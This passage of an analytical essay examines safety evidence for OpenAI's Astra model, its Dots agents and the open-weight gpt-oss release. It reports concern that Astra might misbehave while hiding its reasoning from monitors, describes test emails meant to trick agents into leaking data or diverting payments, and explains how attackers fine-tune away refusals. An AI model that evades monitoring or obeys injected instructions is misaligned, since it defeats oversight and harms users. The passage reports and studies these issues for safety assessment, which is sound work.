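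- OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide long, complicated reasoning inside unrelated text.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because OpenAI partly measures alignment by reading the model's reasoning. It used a monitor to count serious flags in the replayed coding tasks. If, for example, the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misconduct but only 42 percent of Astra's, the two models could have behaved equally badly and still received 73 and 34 flags. Detection may have fallen much less than that, and Astra also did better on tests that checked actions directly, such as the one with planted targets. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the flag counts aren't enough to tell how much.

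Critics objected to the combination of better behaviour and weaker monitoring. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued that people should fear a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better, because a developer would see the same improvement whether the model had become safer or only harder to catch. TNW reported that Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident and co-written the 2025 paper, called Astra's ability to solve hard problems without visible reasoning "extremely concerning".

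The cause of Astra's loss of monitorability is also in dispute. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described a design in which part of the model's reasoning never appears as language. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of the design and that the reports had caused undue alarm. Pachocki also warned against "a race into unmonitorability". OpenAI is fairly confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, while the LessWrong commentary questions whether the design is unrelated to the loss of monitorability. If the cause is a training method, OpenAI can adjust it for the next model more easily than it could give up an efficient design that competitors may copy.

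OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It has not published the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it. Monitorability did not block Astra's release, but it may become a requirement for releasing a later model. OpenAI also has to report to the EU's AI Office because it signed the Code of Practice. TNW noted that these reports must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, which will reveal less about a model that does more of its reasoning out of sight.

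Because Astra is a hosted model, OpenAI can restrict it or return users to Sol if it finds a serious problem. But OpenAI has to notice the problem first, and the agents at Hugging Face had been active for about a week before its security systems raised the alarm.

### Corrections after the launch

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account of the alignment tests. It explained which tests it had built after training Astra, and added that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. To reduce confusion, it also removed a chart comparing how often the models reasoned about being graded or monitored. The revisions did not change the results, but they made the limits of the evidence clearer.

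On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores, which a configuration error had affected, and published results from slightly updated alignment tests. Sol attacked the planted targets in 59.6 percent of runs this time, and Astra again made no attempt. The repeat makes it less likely that Astra's first result was luck, but it covers the same narrow situation.

These additions concern tests and include no figures from public use. The system card, as updated to 29 September, doesn't give the share of legitimate tasks that the new monitor interrupted or how much misconduct it missed. Both figures would help in judging the launch, but only OpenAI has the data.

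### Dots: the same model in a new product

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September and described their safety in an appendix to Astra's system card. A Dot is an always-on agent with its own computer and browser in the cloud. It handles recurring work, contacts its user by text message, email or Slack, and can delegate tasks to other agents. Dots use Astra's weights, and OpenAI kept Astra's capability ratings for them.

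For safety purposes, Dots were still a first release. A user who gives Astra a task usually sees the result soon afterwards, but a Dot may act days later, in response to a stranger's email, after its user has forgotten the original instruction. OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning, since it ran new tests and wrote another internal report on safeguards, which its Safety Advisory Group considered before the launch.

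In new tests of malicious messages, OpenAI sent simulated Dots 50,000 emails, a third of them written to trick the agent into revealing private information, forwarding mail or diverting payments. It recorded no successful attack. Human testers, however, found weaknesses. OpenAI tightened the rules on when a Dot must ask for permission, and judged the remaining attacks hard enough to carry out that it could launch.

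Dots had more trouble with long sequences of work. OpenAI gave the agent a first task, several related tasks and a final one, and often changed what it was allowed to do without telling it directly. OpenAI flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information into a task where it did not belong, in 8.6 percent of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7 percent with ten. It found no severe violations.

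If violations keep accumulating at a similar rate, twelve tasks in sequence is a short test for an agent that may work for months. Most of the violations OpenAI saw had limited consequences, so users and developers could probably correct them. But a user cannot undo the harm of an email that discloses a client's private details. OpenAI could have launched Dots with permission to read and draft but not to send, and added sending once it had evidence from longer use.

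## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a release that cannot be patched or withdrawn

OpenAI can still restrict a Dot or shut the whole service down, but it can't do either with gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights it published on 5 August 2025. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, described them as the company's first open model since GPT-2. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single high-end AI chip, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

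### What still protects people once the weights are public

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could train the refusals out of the models, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI withdrew within days. It reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Deleting the files now would leave those copies in use, outside OpenAI's filters and logs, and OpenAI could not stop their users by closing accounts.

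The only protection left against a determined attacker is the model's lack of dangerous abilities, which lasts only until someone adds them. Refusal training doesn't reliably stop less determined people either, because one person can remove it and share the altered model with everyone. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models (trained them further on a smaller set of material) specifically to disable their safeguards, and a casual user can download one. Altered open image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The developers of those models can't restrict them, whereas xAI could restrict Grok's image editor, though it was slow to do so.

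The model's default behaviour still matters for the many users who mean no harm. A business that builds a medical helpline on gpt-oss gets whatever flaws the model had in August 2025 and may keep them for years. OpenAI warns in the model card that such businesses may need to add their own protections to match those in its hosted products.

### Two delays before the launch

OpenAI planned to release the model in June 2025, but Altman postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, so that delay was about research. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that "this one can't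 be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

The second delay lasted three and a half weeks. A delay that short is worth accepting when problems found later can't be fixed in the copies already in circulation. Three months earlier, OpenAI had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o and repaired the mistake within a week, which it could not have done with gpt-oss.

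### OpenAI's study of worst-case misuse

Developers of open models had usually tested how often the published version refused dangerous requests. Those tests reveal little about what an attacker could do after altering the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore took the attacker's role before OpenAI released the weights (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

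Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, first trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. They then used OpenAI's best internal methods to train versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and kept these versions private. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's framework, because the model was far from the threshold for it.

They compared the altered versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold. For biology, they also used DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

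| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero | Made no difference, because the original never refused these tests |
| Training for more ability | Large gains on many tests, but still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Little or no gain |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others | Worse |
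| Compared with open models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |

No model could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. In SecureBio's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss on average did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity.

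The comparison with the Chinese models was uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not alter those models or give them all the same tools. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the release added little. But it also means the study did not establish how dangerous an attacker could make the Chinese models.

A larger weakness is that the study estimated what a capable attacker could do in mid-2025, while the weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools. They acknowledged that an attacker might gain more by restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Later attackers will also have cheaper computing and better methods. The developer of a hosted model can repeat such a test every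 year and respond to the result, but OpenAI cannot patch or withdraw gpt-oss if a later test gives a worse result.

### What the outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added a test of whether the model could find errors in laboratory procedures.

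METR (2025), which submitted 17 of the recommendations, described the limits of its review. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to show OpenAI its account before publishing it. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

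METR's main criticism was that OpenAI had no clear public criteria for rating a model High. This mattered because o3, the model used for comparison throughout the study, already beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The argument that o3 and gpt-oss were below High therefore depended largely on the remaining test, which covered errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not reveal them or the reasons for them, so outsiders can check the altered models' scores without knowing what score would have stopped the release.

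METR also pointed to a case outside the study's scope. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the retrained model, which an attacker could then build on. The assumed budget of a few million dollars covers only one attacker's spending and leaves out the work that many other people might add to the model over the years.

I think the release was still reasonable on the evidence OpenAI had. 

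### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Because an attacker can remove refusals so easily, researchers have looked for tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones that survive further training. Most methods try to suppress knowledge the model already has, and they usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead tried to stop the model from acquiring the knowledge at all.

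O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for the training data that flagged documents containing two or more terms associated with biological threats. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on fairly harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

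The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions but about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood.

That is a big improvement but a modest barrier, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material to train on, since the harmless stand-in data and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering has other limits too:

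- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a web search. A second safeguard helped with this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.
- Filtering doesn't seem to work for harmful tendencies such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency almost anywhere.
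- The models were small and the tests were multiple-choice, so the results may not hold for a leading model.

OpenAI had less encouraging results after filtering hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the same reduction. This is weak evidence because the two models differed in other ways. Halving a dataset is also a much milder step than removing every flagged document.

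More precise filtering seems to work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to using only about 30 times less compute. The effect grew with model size, which is promising, but it measures how little the model learned, and an attacker may not need 7,000 times the effort to teach it the missing knowledge.

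Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that effort more directly. They filtered the data and trained the model against medical knowledge throughout pre-training. To restore that knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that such results are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studied models trained on proteins instead of text, still calls safeguards for open-weight models an unsolved problem.

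Filtering is also better suited to biology than to cyberattack. A developer can leave much of virology out of the training data and still have a useful general model. But finding a software flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to repair, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI also defended the release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it added beyond that of existing models. Wallace and colleagues gave this more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do so little after release. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can already download an equally capable one.

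gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance over other open models a few weeks earlier. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests. After adding them to the comparison, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

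A series of such decisions can gradually increase the danger. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks the point where a model gives a novice serious help with a weapon, the best open model scores 40, and developers consider a gain of 3 points insignificant. After seven releases that each gain 3 points, the best open model scores 61. No developer decided to cross the threshold, and each can truthfully say that its model added little to the one before. A gain of 3 points could also go undetected, since some of OpenAI's results had margins of error of several points.

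Wallace and colleagues warned of this and advised developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by checking it against the High threshold, so its decision did not rest on the comparison alone. A baseline with a fixed date would also stop the ratchet. OpenAI already uses one when it chooses which dangers to track, asking whether people could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021.

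OpenAI later relied on the gpt-oss study to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. OpenAI reasoned that the new models were versions of gpt-oss with no extra training in biology or cybersecurity, so the earlier worst-case estimate still applied. This seems fair for such a small change, though it would be a poor habit to rely on the previous model's assessment for each new model.

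### How far open models are behind

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found every model they tested well below High for cyberattack. Open models have since improved a great deal. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network as a leading hosted model from November 2025. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open models. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

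Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a more practical test from October. The successor model, GLM-5.3, used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI also measured the gap in cyber ability that month. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in general ability on 3 December by finding when a public hosted model had first reached the same score.

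| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July | Cyberattack | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyberattack | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | General | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days |

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Claude Fable 5 when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, less than five months after Anthropic launched Fable 5 with unusually broad safeguards. The score covers general ability, and the gap in cyber ability seems to be wider, so the score doesn't show that Kimi can attack computers as well as Fable 5's underlying model can. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

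Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had progressed so far that the dispute about restricting Anthropic's no longer mattered. This applies the marginal-risk argument to hosted models, and it undervalues a delay of several months. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Restricting a hosted model can therefore be worthwhile even if an open one will match it within the year, as long as defenders use the time.

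### What supporters of open models answer

Supporters of open release object that this accounting leaves out most of the benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who use a phone to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. Mozilla argues that none of them could have gotten what they needed from a paid, hosted service. Open models also let a hospital or company keep its data on its own computers, and no provider can change or retire them, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

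Open weights also help safety research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent researchers to study a model close to the frontier, and AISI does some of its own research on open weights. Open models can also cost less to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the hosted models it used for comparison and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small security team could test its own network at the lower price. An open model also would not redirect the team's work to a weaker model, as Fable 5 did with Rob Lee's work.

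These are strong reasons to publish weights in general, but weaker reasons to publish the most dangerous ones. A cassava model, for example, can be useful without being able to write exploits. The research argument applies more directly to leading models, since a weak model may lack the behaviour that researchers want to study. But a developer could give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them.

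Casper and colleagues recommend developing ways to stage an open release, with partial access before the weights are published. A developer could host the model for a few months first, while withdrawing it is still possible. This would reveal many faults in reliability and behavior, but less about what people can do after altering the weights, so the developer would still need a worst-case study like OpenAI's. The developer would also have to keep the weights from leaking in the meantime.

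### Theft as an unplanned open release

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights does not get the safeguards that run outside the model, such as Fable 5's classifiers or the monitor on Astra's tools. The thief could also train the model to stop refusing requests, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

The weights of gpt-oss-120b fill 60.8 gibibytes, which an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer in about an hour and a half. Larger models take longer to copy, but a thief can spread the transfer over weeks.

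Stolen weights would probably reach fewer people than published ones, since a government or criminal group has reasons to keep them to itself. That does little to reduce the risk of harms that a single user can cause, because the few people with access would be the ones most likely to misuse the model. The developer might not know about the theft, and the public could not prepare as it can when a company announces an open release.

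AI companies claim only limited protection against theft of their model weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, does not cover sophisticated insiders, and the company has cited RAND's finding that nobody can yet keep out the most capable state attackers. No theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring because victims may not notice a theft.

Weights therefore have to be secure by the time a model becomes dangerous, which may be well before any launch. OpenAI already tests versions of its hosted models that rarely refuse, which gives a rough idea of what a thief could do with the model. A study like the one for gpt-oss would give a better estimate, because a thief can also train the model to be more capable. If the risk turned out to be unacceptable, the developer would know that it could justify keeping the model only if its security was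 good enough, and could judge whether it was.
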